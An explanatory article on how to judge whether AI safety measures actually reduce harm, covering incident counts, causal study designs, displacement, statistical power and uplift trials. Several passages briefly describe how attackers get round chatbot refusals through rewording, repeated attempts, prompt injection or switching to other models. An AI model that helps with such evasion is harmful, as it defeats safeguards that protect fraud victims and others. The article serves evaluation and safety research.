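# Independent monitoring of whether AI safety measures reduce harm

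## What it means to show that a safety measure reduced harm

A safety measure is something that a developer, a deployer (a business that builds someone else's model into its own product) or a government does to an AI system or its use to prevent harm. Developers, for example, train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit who may use the strongest models, and let outsiders test models before release. Legislators require safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

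A safety measure works if fewer people come to harm than would have without it. Developers publish a lot about their measures, but little of it directly shows whether those measures reduce harm. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because the harm happens outside the company and partly because it is logically impossible to observe the same year both with and without the measure.

### From the measure to the harm

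Suppose a chatbot will write a convincing fake bank text for anyone who asks, urging the reader to "confirm" an account number. Fraudsters send these texts, and some of their targets lose money. The company trains the chatbot to refuse. That training is the safety measure, the first of four links in a chain. The second link is model behaviour. In the company's tests, the chatbot used to comply with 80 out of 100 such requests, and now it complies with 10. The third link is use, which is what the fraudsters do once the chatbot starts refusing them. The fourth is the harm, which is the money people lose.

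An improvement at one link does not necessarily carry over to the next. A fraudster whose request is refused can claim to be preparing a course for bank staff, ask another company's chatbot, reuse last month's message, or simply try again. Even a 90% refusal rate is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

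The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, examined what developers report about prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. The success rate of these attacks has fallen over time, but skilled attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. These figures are useful for understanding how models behave, but they don't show who attacked deployed systems, for what purpose, or whether anyone was harmed.

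Most published evidence covers only model behaviour, though "most" is a judgement rather than a count. In the next full edition of the same review, for example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover 17 technical safeguards, from filtering training data to watermarking output. They discuss how robust each one is and how easily attackers can defeat it, but give no figure for the injuries or losses any of them averted.

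Even model behaviour is hard to determine outside a test. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Harmful use can also move from a system with the safety measure to one without it, which is called displacement. It can move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to Bengio and colleagues in the 2025 update, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A filter on a company's own image service has no effect on those modified models. The finding does not show whether such filters pushed offenders towards open models or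 whether the offenders started there.

### The terms, and who can see what

A harm outcome is an injury, loss or violation that people suffer in the world, so a dangerous answer in a test doesn't count. An intermediate measure tracks something between the safety measure and the harm, such as the refusal rate in the bank example or the number of accounts that the company closed for fraud. Intermediate measures are quick to collect and cost little, but it can be hard to tell whether a rise or a fall is good news. A rise in closed accounts could equally well mean that the company has become better at catching fraudsters or that it has more of them to catch.

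Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles for a car, conversations for a chatbot, or images for an image generator. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. A safety measure's effect is the difference between the harm that occurred and the counterfactual, which is the harm that would have occurred without the measure. Investigators can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it, usually by comparison with people, places or periods that did not have the measure.

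An observable is a quantity that someone can use to judge harm or a measure's effect on it. In the bank example, different parties have access to different observables. Anyone with an account can test the refusal rate, but only the company can read the conversations. The victims and their banks know the losses, but they rarely know which chatbot wrote the message, or whether a chatbot wrote it. So no single party can trace a loss to a conversation and then to a change in the model's training.

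An independent monitor is a body that chooses its questions, obtains its data and publishes its findings without needing the consent of the company it observes. This definition deliberately excludes a university team that picks its own questions but uses data the company may withdraw, and an auditor who needs the client's permission to publish.

### What a count of incidents can hide

The number nearest to hand is often a count of incidents, that is, of reported events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Three quantities multiply to give such a count:

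reported incidents = harm rate × exposure × chance of being reported

This is true by definition as long as each report refers to one real event. If a database includes near misses as well as injuries, the harm rate in the formula has to include near misses too.

In the bank example, the harm rate might halve from one year to the next while use of the chatbot triples and victims become twice as likely to report what happened, perhaps because a newspaper has covered the story.

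| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, per million conversations | 4 | 2 | × ½ |
| Exposure, million conversations | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| People harmed | 400 | 600 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of being reported | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The count triples, since ½ × 3 × 2 = 3, although each conversation is half as dangerous as before. More people also lose money, 600 instead of 400, because use grew faster than safety improved. A regulator who wants to know whether the training helped should look at the rate of harm per conversation, while a charity planning its staffing to help fraud victims needs the total number of victims.

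Knowing the exposure is not enough to correct the count of reports. An outsider who divides reports by conversations gets 0.2 per million in both years and concludes that nothing changed. To detect that the harm rate halved, the outsider also needs an estimate of the chance that a harm is reported, for instance from a survey of victims. Reports can also fall while harm rises. If use stays level, the harm rate doubles, and fading public interest makes victims only a quarter as likely to report, the count falls by half.

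The chance that a harm is reported is seldom stable. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one practitioner complained that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage. Others pointed to a lack of incentives to report at all. The report also notes that each incident database applies its own criteria, and that a harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any one person's case. The chance of such a harm being reported may be close to zero, and the count of reports will then stay near zero even if the rate of harm changes.

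Even if someone measured all three quantities, a halved harm rate would not show how much harm the training prevented. The same fall from 4 to 2 harms per million conversations could have different explanations. Banks may have begun to hold suspicious payments in the same year, and if that alone would have brought the rate down to 2, the training achieved nothing. Or fraudsters may have become more skilled, so that the rate would have risen to 6 without the training. In that case the training prevented 4 harms per million conversations, or 1,200 over the year, minus any harm that moved to other chatbots.

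### How official reviews judge the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest official attempt to summarise what researchers know about safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. It makes no policy recommendations. In the foreword to the November 2025 update, Bengio writes that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". Bengio and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of shared metrics and methods for judging how well safeguards work in real use over time. They add that companies build and release models so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

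The update cites an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, of 20 organisations that take part in a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Few of them disclosed their full methods or checked systematically whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Bengio and colleagues also mention other research, which found that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. If that is right, in many cases the companies themselves have not worked out whether their safety measures reduce harm, so disclosure alone would not tell outsiders.

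The 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, reaches much the same conclusion about both risk management and technical safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence of the real-world effectiveness of risk management, meaning practices such as audits, risk assessments and release decisions, "remains limited", and they attribute this to the lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They also find limited evidence of how well technical safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and wide variation in how much developers disclose. They consider it too early to assess in detail how recent laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, affect risk outcomes.

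Bengio and colleagues sound more confident about some individual measures in the same edition. For example, they describe content filters as a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse. Since they also say that evidence from real use is limited, this is best read as a judgement about model behaviour. It means that filters stop a large share of bad outputs, but it doesn't establish how many people they spare from harm.

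A safeguard can save many people even if nobody measures its effect, so none of this shows that safeguards fail. Legislators therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, approaches the question through monitoring and shows how far current practice is from measuring harm outcomes. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside specialists and a larger one for a consortium of companies and researchers. (The attendance figures for the three are 33, 26 and 157, which add up to 216, but the text gives the total as over 250.) Its staff also read 87 papers, and reviewers sorted the participants' comments and the papers' contents by theme. The publication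 is an orderly record of what practitioners find difficult and contains no measurements of its own.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether it is transparent to them and of high quality
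- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

To keep the task tractable, Rao and colleagues consider only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends, the spread of AI models and the measurement of adoption. The last category, "large-scale impacts", therefore covers properties of the system that have wide effects, rather than the effects themselves. In the bank example, the scheme would track the refusal rate, the filter's uptime and the company's compliance with the law. It would not track fraud losses or growth in the number of users, which is the nearest thing to a measure of exposure. This is a reasonable boundary for a first survey of a wide field, but a company could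 do well in all six categories without anyone learning whether fewer people had lost money.

Several workshop participants raised some of these problems themselves. They mentioned Goodhart's Law, the tendency of an indicator to become less useful once people use it as a target, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful rather than where the answer is likely to be. Both objections apply to refusal rates. One participant asked how anyone can trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Participants repeatedly discussed who should do the monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

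### What experts believed in 2024

Where measurements are missing, policymakers often turn to expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 specialists to rate 27 safety measures, and 76 completed the survey. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. They rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce risk in four areas named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

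Depending on the area, 70 to 91% of respondents thought that incident reporting and sharing security information would reduce the risk. The range was 70 to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62 to 87% for outside audits before release, and 51 to 84% for filters on inputs and outputs. At least 91% of respondents considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

These percentages record what a particular group believed in August 2024 about a hypothetical situation. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator monitored them. Those assumptions rule out most of the ways a measure can fail in practice, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be too optimistic as a result. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who answered, so the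 sample included few of the people who would have to carry out the measures. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it.

Incident reporting, the favourite measure, is also hard to evaluate. If it works as its supporters hope, incidents will first become more likely to be reported, so the recorded count will rise. Anyone who judged the measure by that count would conclude that it had failed.

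Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence, including data on changes in incident rates and on concrete safety outcomes, and do not present the ratings as a substitute for it. Several of their respondents suggested collecting this evidence through A/B tests on models in active use, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares what happens.

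## Separating a measure's effect from everything else that changed

Some of the surveyed experts proposed A/B tests, which are one way to estimate a counterfactual. Economists and medical researchers have developed several others, mostly for situations where experiments are impossible. Each depends on an assumption that the data can support but not fully confirm.

### Five designs

In a randomised rollout, a company chooses at random who gets the safety measure first. For example, the developer of a companion chatbot could switch on a filter that steers conversations about self-harm towards a crisis line for a random half of its users, then compare hospital visits in the two halves six months later. New models, news stories and school holidays affect both halves alike, so they cancel out in the comparison. The design assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another user's outcome.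 This is plausible for a filter that protects the person typing, but less plausible for the refusal training in the bank example, because a fraudster with two accounts can use whichever one still complies.

Researchers can also randomise within a single task. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) sets out a way to do this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Researchers insert checks, such as verification or screening, at random points in an agent's run and estimate how each check changes the final result. A check's effect depends on the situation at that moment and on what the agent does afterwards, so a fixed benchmark gives little idea of its value. However, this method measures the result of the task rather than harm to a person.

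People often ignore a measure that a company offers them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they use it, and the effect on those who comply. Suppose a company offers parental controls to a random half of families. That half has 90 incidents and the other half has 100, so the offer cut incidents by 10%. If the families who switched the controls on would otherwise have had 20 incidents, and the offer did nothing for the rest, the controls cut incidents among the families who used them from 20 to 10, or by 50%. A legislator who wants to make companies offer the controls needs the 10% figure, while an engineer who wants to know whether the controls work needs the 50% figure.

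In a staggered rollout, the measure reaches different countries or products at different times. If fraud losses fall in Ireland after January, in Canada after April and in Japan after July, each time just after the chatbot there began refusing fraud-related requests, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The design assumes that the order of adoption is unrelated to how harm would have changed without the measure. Companies often violate this assumption by starting where the problem is worst, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the company does.

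Age-verification laws in the US offer an example from outside AI. Since January 2023, more than 20 states have passed laws requiring websites with substantial adult content to check visitors' ages. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that had such a law with a "synthetic control", a combination of states without one, used to estimate what would have happened without the law.

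An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. Investigators extend the trend from before the measure and compare it with what happened afterwards. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) shows why a simple before-and-after comparison is not enough, using a case in which outcomes were already improving before an AI system arrived. In the bank example, losses might run at 100, 90 and 80 in the three years before the refusal training and at 75 and 70 in the two years after. Extending the old trend gives 70 and 60, so losses were higher than expected even though the average fell from 90 to 72.5. Investigators must assume that the old trend would have continued without the measure. Outsiders often have to settle for this design, for instance when they study xAI's restrictions on the image tools of its chatbot Grok. It worked well in research on whether smaller packs of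 paracetamol reduced overdose deaths.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. If losses fall by 30% in a country where the chatbot refuses and by 20% in a neighbouring country where it does not, investigators attribute the difference of 10 percentage points to the refusals. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that losses would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the measure. *Beyond Code* (2025) used a country's 2023 ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment of this kind, comparing that country's software developers with developers elsewhere.

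An age limit offers another comparison. Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI, a platform for user-made chatbot characters, has barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. Investigators could compare people a few months under 18 with people a few months over, and look for a sudden jump in harm at 18. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the same age. That assumption is harder to defend at 18, because many people leave school and gain the right to buy alcohol at about that time. The estimate also applies only to people near the age limit, so it reveals little about 13-year-olds.

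False ages also make the comparison less reliable. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's enforcement as weak and says users can easily sign up with a false age. Investigators who sort users by stated age would count some 17-year-olds as adults, so they need true birth dates from another source.

A University of Newcastle team applied the design to Australia's social media law, which since 10 December 2025 has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. According to EducationHQ's *Australia's social media age restrictions showing limited early impact*, the team followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. It found no clear break in use at the age limit. A sample of 408 could easily miss a small break, but use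 had changed so little that there was not much effect on harm to measure.

Investigators also have to decide which harms to count. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, some users said age restrictions had taken away something that helped them cope. A study of such restrictions that counted only sexual content would miss any distress the restrictions caused.

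### What else changes

Developers often release a new safety measure together with a new model. If the new model is more useful to fraudsters, an interrupted time series cannot separate the model's effect on fraud from the measure's. A developer could separate the two effects by adding the measure to the old model first, or by delaying the measure for some users of the new model.

As more people use a chatbot, the mix of users changes. Early users may include an unusually large share of people who want to test its limits. When millions of office workers join them, harm per conversation falls even if the safety measure has no effect.

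Users and attackers also adapt, so an effect measured after three months may be gone after two years. People can get around legal limits too, so a country that bans a product may be a poor comparison group for measuring what happens without it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimated ChatGPT use from the text of scientific preprints and found more of it in countries without legal access than in countries with it. Over 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the result may reflect something particular to Chinese science, and it doesn't show that prohibition increased use.

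Governments and companies tend to adopt several measures at once, especially after a scandal. Australia's social media age limit shows that even a good study can do little about this. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the online safety regulator's evaluation plan, provides for five waves of surveys over two years, smartphone tracking for some participants, and links to school and health records. But the law applies nationwide, so there is no unexposed group, and other child-safety policies are in force at the same time. Among other things, eSafety will compare children who follow the restrictions with children who do not. The two groups probably differed beforehand, for example in how strict their parents are. eSafety acknowledges that such comparisons cannot fully rule out other explanations, and expects stronger evidence that the law contributed to a change than that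 it was the only cause.

A subtler problem is risk compensation, in which people take less care because they feel protected. Suppose a hospital chatbot gives a wrong dose in 10 of every 1,000 answers and nurses catch 80% of these errors, so 2 reach patients. A new filter cuts the errors to 5, but the nurses hear about it, check less carefully and catch only half, so an average of 2.5 reach patients. Patients are slightly worse off even though the filter halved the chatbot's errors. Testing the chatbot alone could not reveal this, because it was the nurses' behaviour that changed.

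### Displacement

Suppose people attempt 1,000 harmful uses of a chatbot, all of which would have succeeded, and a new safeguard blocks 800. The company reports an 80% reduction. But if 60% of the blocked attempts succeed on another system, 480 of them still lead to harm. Together with the 200 that the safeguard missed, that makes 680 harmful uses, a net reduction of 32%.

If b is the share of attempts that the safeguard blocks and d is the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere, the net reduction is b × (1 − d), or 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. This calculation assumes that every success is equally harmful. If each use of the other system does two-thirds more harm, perhaps because that system has no safeguards, the 480 displaced uses do as much harm as the 800 blocked uses would have done, and the safeguard has no net benefit.

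The company can observe b in its own logs, but d depends on what people do after they leave. Lang and colleagues used Google searches to look for this movement. Three months after the age-check laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than in the synthetic control. Searches for a large site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services, which can disguise a user's location, were 23.6% higher. These percentages start from different volumes, so they can't be subtracted from one another. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, though Lang and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated for the sites they studied. They conclude that overall consumption probably fell, but that many users moved to providers without age checks. Someone evaluating only the compliant site would have missed that movement and judged the laws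 a success.

*Beyond Code* argues that developers in the country with the ban could not have switched to another general-purpose model, because none was publicly available there between February and May 2023. The paper also checks for use of VPNs and of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Many chatbots and open models are now available, so an investigator studying a similar ban today would have to measure switching rather than argue that it was impossible.

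Displacement can also distort the comparison group. Suppose chatbots A and B each have 1,000 harmful uses. A safeguard cuts A's number to 200, but 480 of the 800 prevented uses move to B, raising its number to 1,480. An investigator who uses B as the comparison subtracts B's change (+480) from A's change (−800) and gets −1,280. This would be a 128% reduction in A's harmful uses, which is impossible. The true net fall across both chatbots is 320 uses.

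Users moving into the comparison group can also make a measure's effect look too small. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimated how Google's AI search affected activity on the discussion site Reddit, with Reddit's adult communities as the comparison group. Age-check laws elsewhere may have sent new users to those communities. That would have raised activity there for a reason unrelated to AI search and made the estimated benefit of AI search too small. The safest remedy is to count harm across the whole population, whatever its source, and to choose a comparison group that displaced users cannot easily join.

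### How many events it takes to detect a change

Even a sound design fails if there are too few events. Statisticians conventionally ask for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect.

Consider two equal periods, one before the measure and one after, with the same exposure in each. If the measure does nothing, each event is equally likely to fall in either period. If it halves the harm rate, only a third of the events fall in the second period. The total number of events needed to tell a half from a third is approximately

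N = (1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔))² ÷ (½ − ⅓)² ≈ 68

The investigators need about 45 events before the measure and 23 after it. If 10 events a year occurred beforehand, that takes about four and a half years on each side, or nine in all. The wait grows quickly as the effect shrinks.

| True fall in harm | Events needed in total | Years on each side, at 10 events a year before |
|---|---|---|
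| 80% | 15 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 68 | 4.5 |
| 32% | 214 | 13 |
| 20% | 633 | 35 |

The formula is only rough with as few as 15 events. Displacement makes the effect much harder to detect. The company that expected an 80% fall would plan a study of two and a half years, but detecting the true net fall of 32% would take about 25 years.

Weak compliance also makes a measure's effect harder to detect. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that eSafety found teenage use had fallen from 86% to 81% three months into the age limit. If all users faced equal harm and everyone who stopped escaped it entirely, total harm would fall by about 6%. An investigator would need more than 8,000 events to detect a fall that small.

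The formula also assumes that events are independent, but harms from AI often come in clusters. One fraud campaign, for example, can have hundreds of victims, so investigators would need closer to 68 campaigns than 68 victims. They can shorten the wait by pooling data from several countries, or by counting a milder, more common harm that the measure affects in the same way.

### Harms too rare to count

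Counting incidents does not work for the worst outcomes, because they are too rare. Suppose a type of catastrophe happens on average once in 50 years. Even if the safety measure does nothing, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−10/50), or about 82%. If the measure halves the risk, the chance is about 90%. If someone initially thought the measure was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, ten years without a catastrophe should raise their probability that it works from 50% to only 52.5%. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 50 years.

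Nobody can judge measures against catastrophic risk by waiting for catastrophes. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that historical data are sparse or absent for severe, unlikely risks. They add that expert judgement may have to replace the missing data, but that researchers have hardly explored its limits in this field. They also point to the nuclear industry, where engineers map the sequences of events that lead to an accident. Investigators can then estimate how often each step occurs, although multiplying these estimates together introduces further assumptions.

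The remaining option is to count precursors and near misses. A precursor is a step towards a catastrophe, such as a model giving an attacker working instructions for a weapon. A near miss is a sequence of events that would have ended in serious harm but for luck or a last safeguard. Both happen often enough to study. If there are 100 near misses a year and one in 5,000 becomes a catastrophe, there will be one catastrophe every 50 years on average. If a measure halved the number of near misses, the change would be detectable with less than six months of data from before and after it.

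Whether the risk of catastrophe also halves depends on which near misses the measure prevented. If it stopped clumsy and skilled attackers in equal proportion, one in 5,000 near misses still becomes a catastrophe, so catastrophes become half as frequent. If it stopped only clumsy attackers who would never have succeeded, the risk has not changed, and the 50 remaining near misses are twice as dangerous on average.

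A precursor is a valid stand-in for a harm only if it captures the measure's whole effect on that harm, and if the ratio between precursor and harm stays the same once the measure is in place. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the 1980s showed that correlation between the two is not enough. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave survivors drugs to suppress the irregular beats. In the trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

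A milder example from AI also shows an intermediate measure changing without the outcome. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that after a platform gave its users an AI writing tool, the trends in the petitions' length, vocabulary and reading level all turned upwards, but the petitions did no better. Using polished text as a proxy for successful campaigning would therefore have led to a wrong judgment of the tool.

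The most common stand-in for harm in AI safety is a test score. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) contrast these scores with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of a collision, so a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark, wrote 20 versions of each with small changes in wording or format, and tested 11 models on them. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one by as much as 20%. The models were fairly small, and the experiment measured how unstable the scores are, not what happened to users. The results are good evidence against reading much into a small difference between scores, but they don't prove that scores are unrelated to harm. Ziosi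 and colleagues treat that relationship as an open problem.

Researchers could test a proposed precursor on harms that are common enough to count. If measures that halved successful attacks on chatbots also roughly halved fraud losses across several products and countries, successful attacks would be a reasonable stand-in for fraud. The same relationship might not hold for catastrophes, because few people attempt them and those who do may be far more determined. As with incident reports, the method of counting must also be independent of the measure, or better detection can look like growing danger.

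### What long observation adds and breaks

Observing a measure for years allows time for events to accumulate, attackers to adapt, and slow effects to appear. eSafety expects that some outcomes of the Australian age limit may take 5 to 10 years to emerge, but its evaluation follows families for two years.

Comparisons also become less reliable over time. A chatbot may keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it several times. Newspapers shift their coverage from one kind of incident to another, and database maintainers change their categories. Participants also drop out of long studies, and eSafety expects to lose about half of its sample at each survey wave. If half of the remaining families left at each of the four follow-ups, one in sixteen would remain at the end, and those families might not resemble the ones that left.

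Investigators can manage some of this by fixing their definitions before they start, with worked examples of what counts as an incident and what does not. If a definition has to change, they can link the old and new series by classifying the same sample of cases under both definitions. They can also record the model version with every incident to check whether a sudden change coincides with a new model.

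They should also register their analyses in advance. An investigator with three possible outcomes, three possible start dates and two comparison groups can run 18 analyses. If the measure does nothing and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the investigator may still be tempted to report only the significant results. On the petition platform, for example, the writing tool's full launch came six months after its first A/B tests, so the researchers had to decide which date counted as the interruption. They chose the date of the first tests and published their reasons.

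eSafety is publishing its analysis plans on a public research platform. Lang and colleagues registered theirs too, and then repeated the analysis under many reasonable sets of choices to see whether the results held. A study that lasts ten years can't foresee everything, so its plan will need amendments, which investigators should date and publish before they look at the data concerned.

### How a safety rule can lower safety

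Even measures that seem harmless need this scrutiny. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a minimum safety standard can reduce safety.

In the model, an upstream firm builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A downstream firm adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. The firms share the revenue that safety earns, but each pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level and the cost equals the square of the improvement. If the firms split the revenue equally, the upstream firm raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the downstream firm raises it to 0.5.

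Now a regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The upstream firm knows its partner must reach 0.49 regardless, so it stops investing in safety, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The upstream firm earns half of 0.49, or 0.245, and spends nothing. Before the rule it earned 0.25 and spent 0.0625, which left 0.1875. The downstream firm now makes the whole safety investment and keeps almost nothing, though still slightly more than if it withdrew.

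That drop is tiny, but the same formulas give larger ones. If the firms split the revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the standard, so a standard of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. A standard at or above 0.5 cannot lower safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both firms get a share, some weak standard lowers safety.

When the regulator sets standards for both firms, requiring 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, final safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both would have liked this arrangement from the start, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

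The proof makes the strong assumptions that safety is a single number that customers pay for, that both firms know each other's costs, that penalties ensure full compliance, and that the standard applies only downstream and is lower than what the market already delivers. The model also leaves out firms' concerns about lawsuits and reputation, which could keep an upstream firm investing. Laufer and colleagues present no data from an actual market, so the result shows that the outcome is possible but not how often it occurs.

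An inspector could easily overlook this possibility. In the example, the downstream firm complies fully and spends more on safety than before, so an inspector who checked only that firm would record an improvement. To discover the decline, someone would have to measure the safety of the finished product before and after the rule, compare the change with that in a market where the rule did not apply, and find out what the upstream firm had stopped doing.

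## Controlled experiments on AI systems and their users

Experiments work well for studying the intermediate steps between a safety measure and its effect on harm. Researchers can run the same model with and without a measure and compare its behaviour. They can also give a model to some people and not to others, and compare what the two groups can do. Experiments usually can't measure the resulting harm, because no ethics board would let volunteers build a weapon or commit fraud.

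### What novices could do in a laboratory

AI developers worry that a chatbot could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models helped novices in biology. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

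Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks trying to teach themselves the techniques for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone and without protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. All the materials were harmless versions of the real ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

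The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

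Partial progress is more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or may have more than doubled it. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

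Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and people may learn to handle cells better from a video than from written instructions.

The models ran without safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. No group used the same models with the classifiers on. The trial therefore estimates how much the models add to a novice's ability, but not how much of that gain the classifiers would remove.

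The result from Hong and colleagues suggests an upper limit on how many novice successes classifiers could prevent. If 10 in 100 novices succeed at a task without AI and 14 succeed with it, even a perfect classifier could prevent only 4 successes per 100 novices, or about 16 if the true ratio is at the top of the study's interval. The limit for all safeguards together may be higher, because a model keeps its refusal training when someone switches off the classifiers. The estimate also applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

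### Measuring what a safeguard removes

To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers would need to compare three groups: people without AI, people using a model with the safeguard, and people using the same model without it. Two recent proposals each include part of this design.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to measure "harmful capability uplift", how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what ordinary tools allow. They calculate it by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to find out whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. Their basic design does not vary the safeguards, though they call for studies that do.

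In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. A model that gives no dangerous help may have good safeguards, or it may lack the knowledge to give such help. If it lacks the knowledge, its safeguards remain unproven and could fail in a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues compared four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability using chemistry questions mild enough to get past the filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of these questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The comparison shows that models with similar capability can differ greatly in how often they comply with dangerous requests, but it doesn't isolate the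 effect of any one safeguard.

Suppose 6 in 100 people succeed at a task without AI, 18 succeed with the unprotected model and 9 with the protected one. The safeguard has cut the uplift ratio from 3 to 1.5 and removed 9 of the 12 extra successes, or 75%. An investigator who left out the group without AI would see a fall from 18 to 9 and report that the safeguard removed half of the danger. If the investigator instead left out the group with the unprotected model, they would see only a small uplift and couldn't tell whether the safeguard had kept it small.

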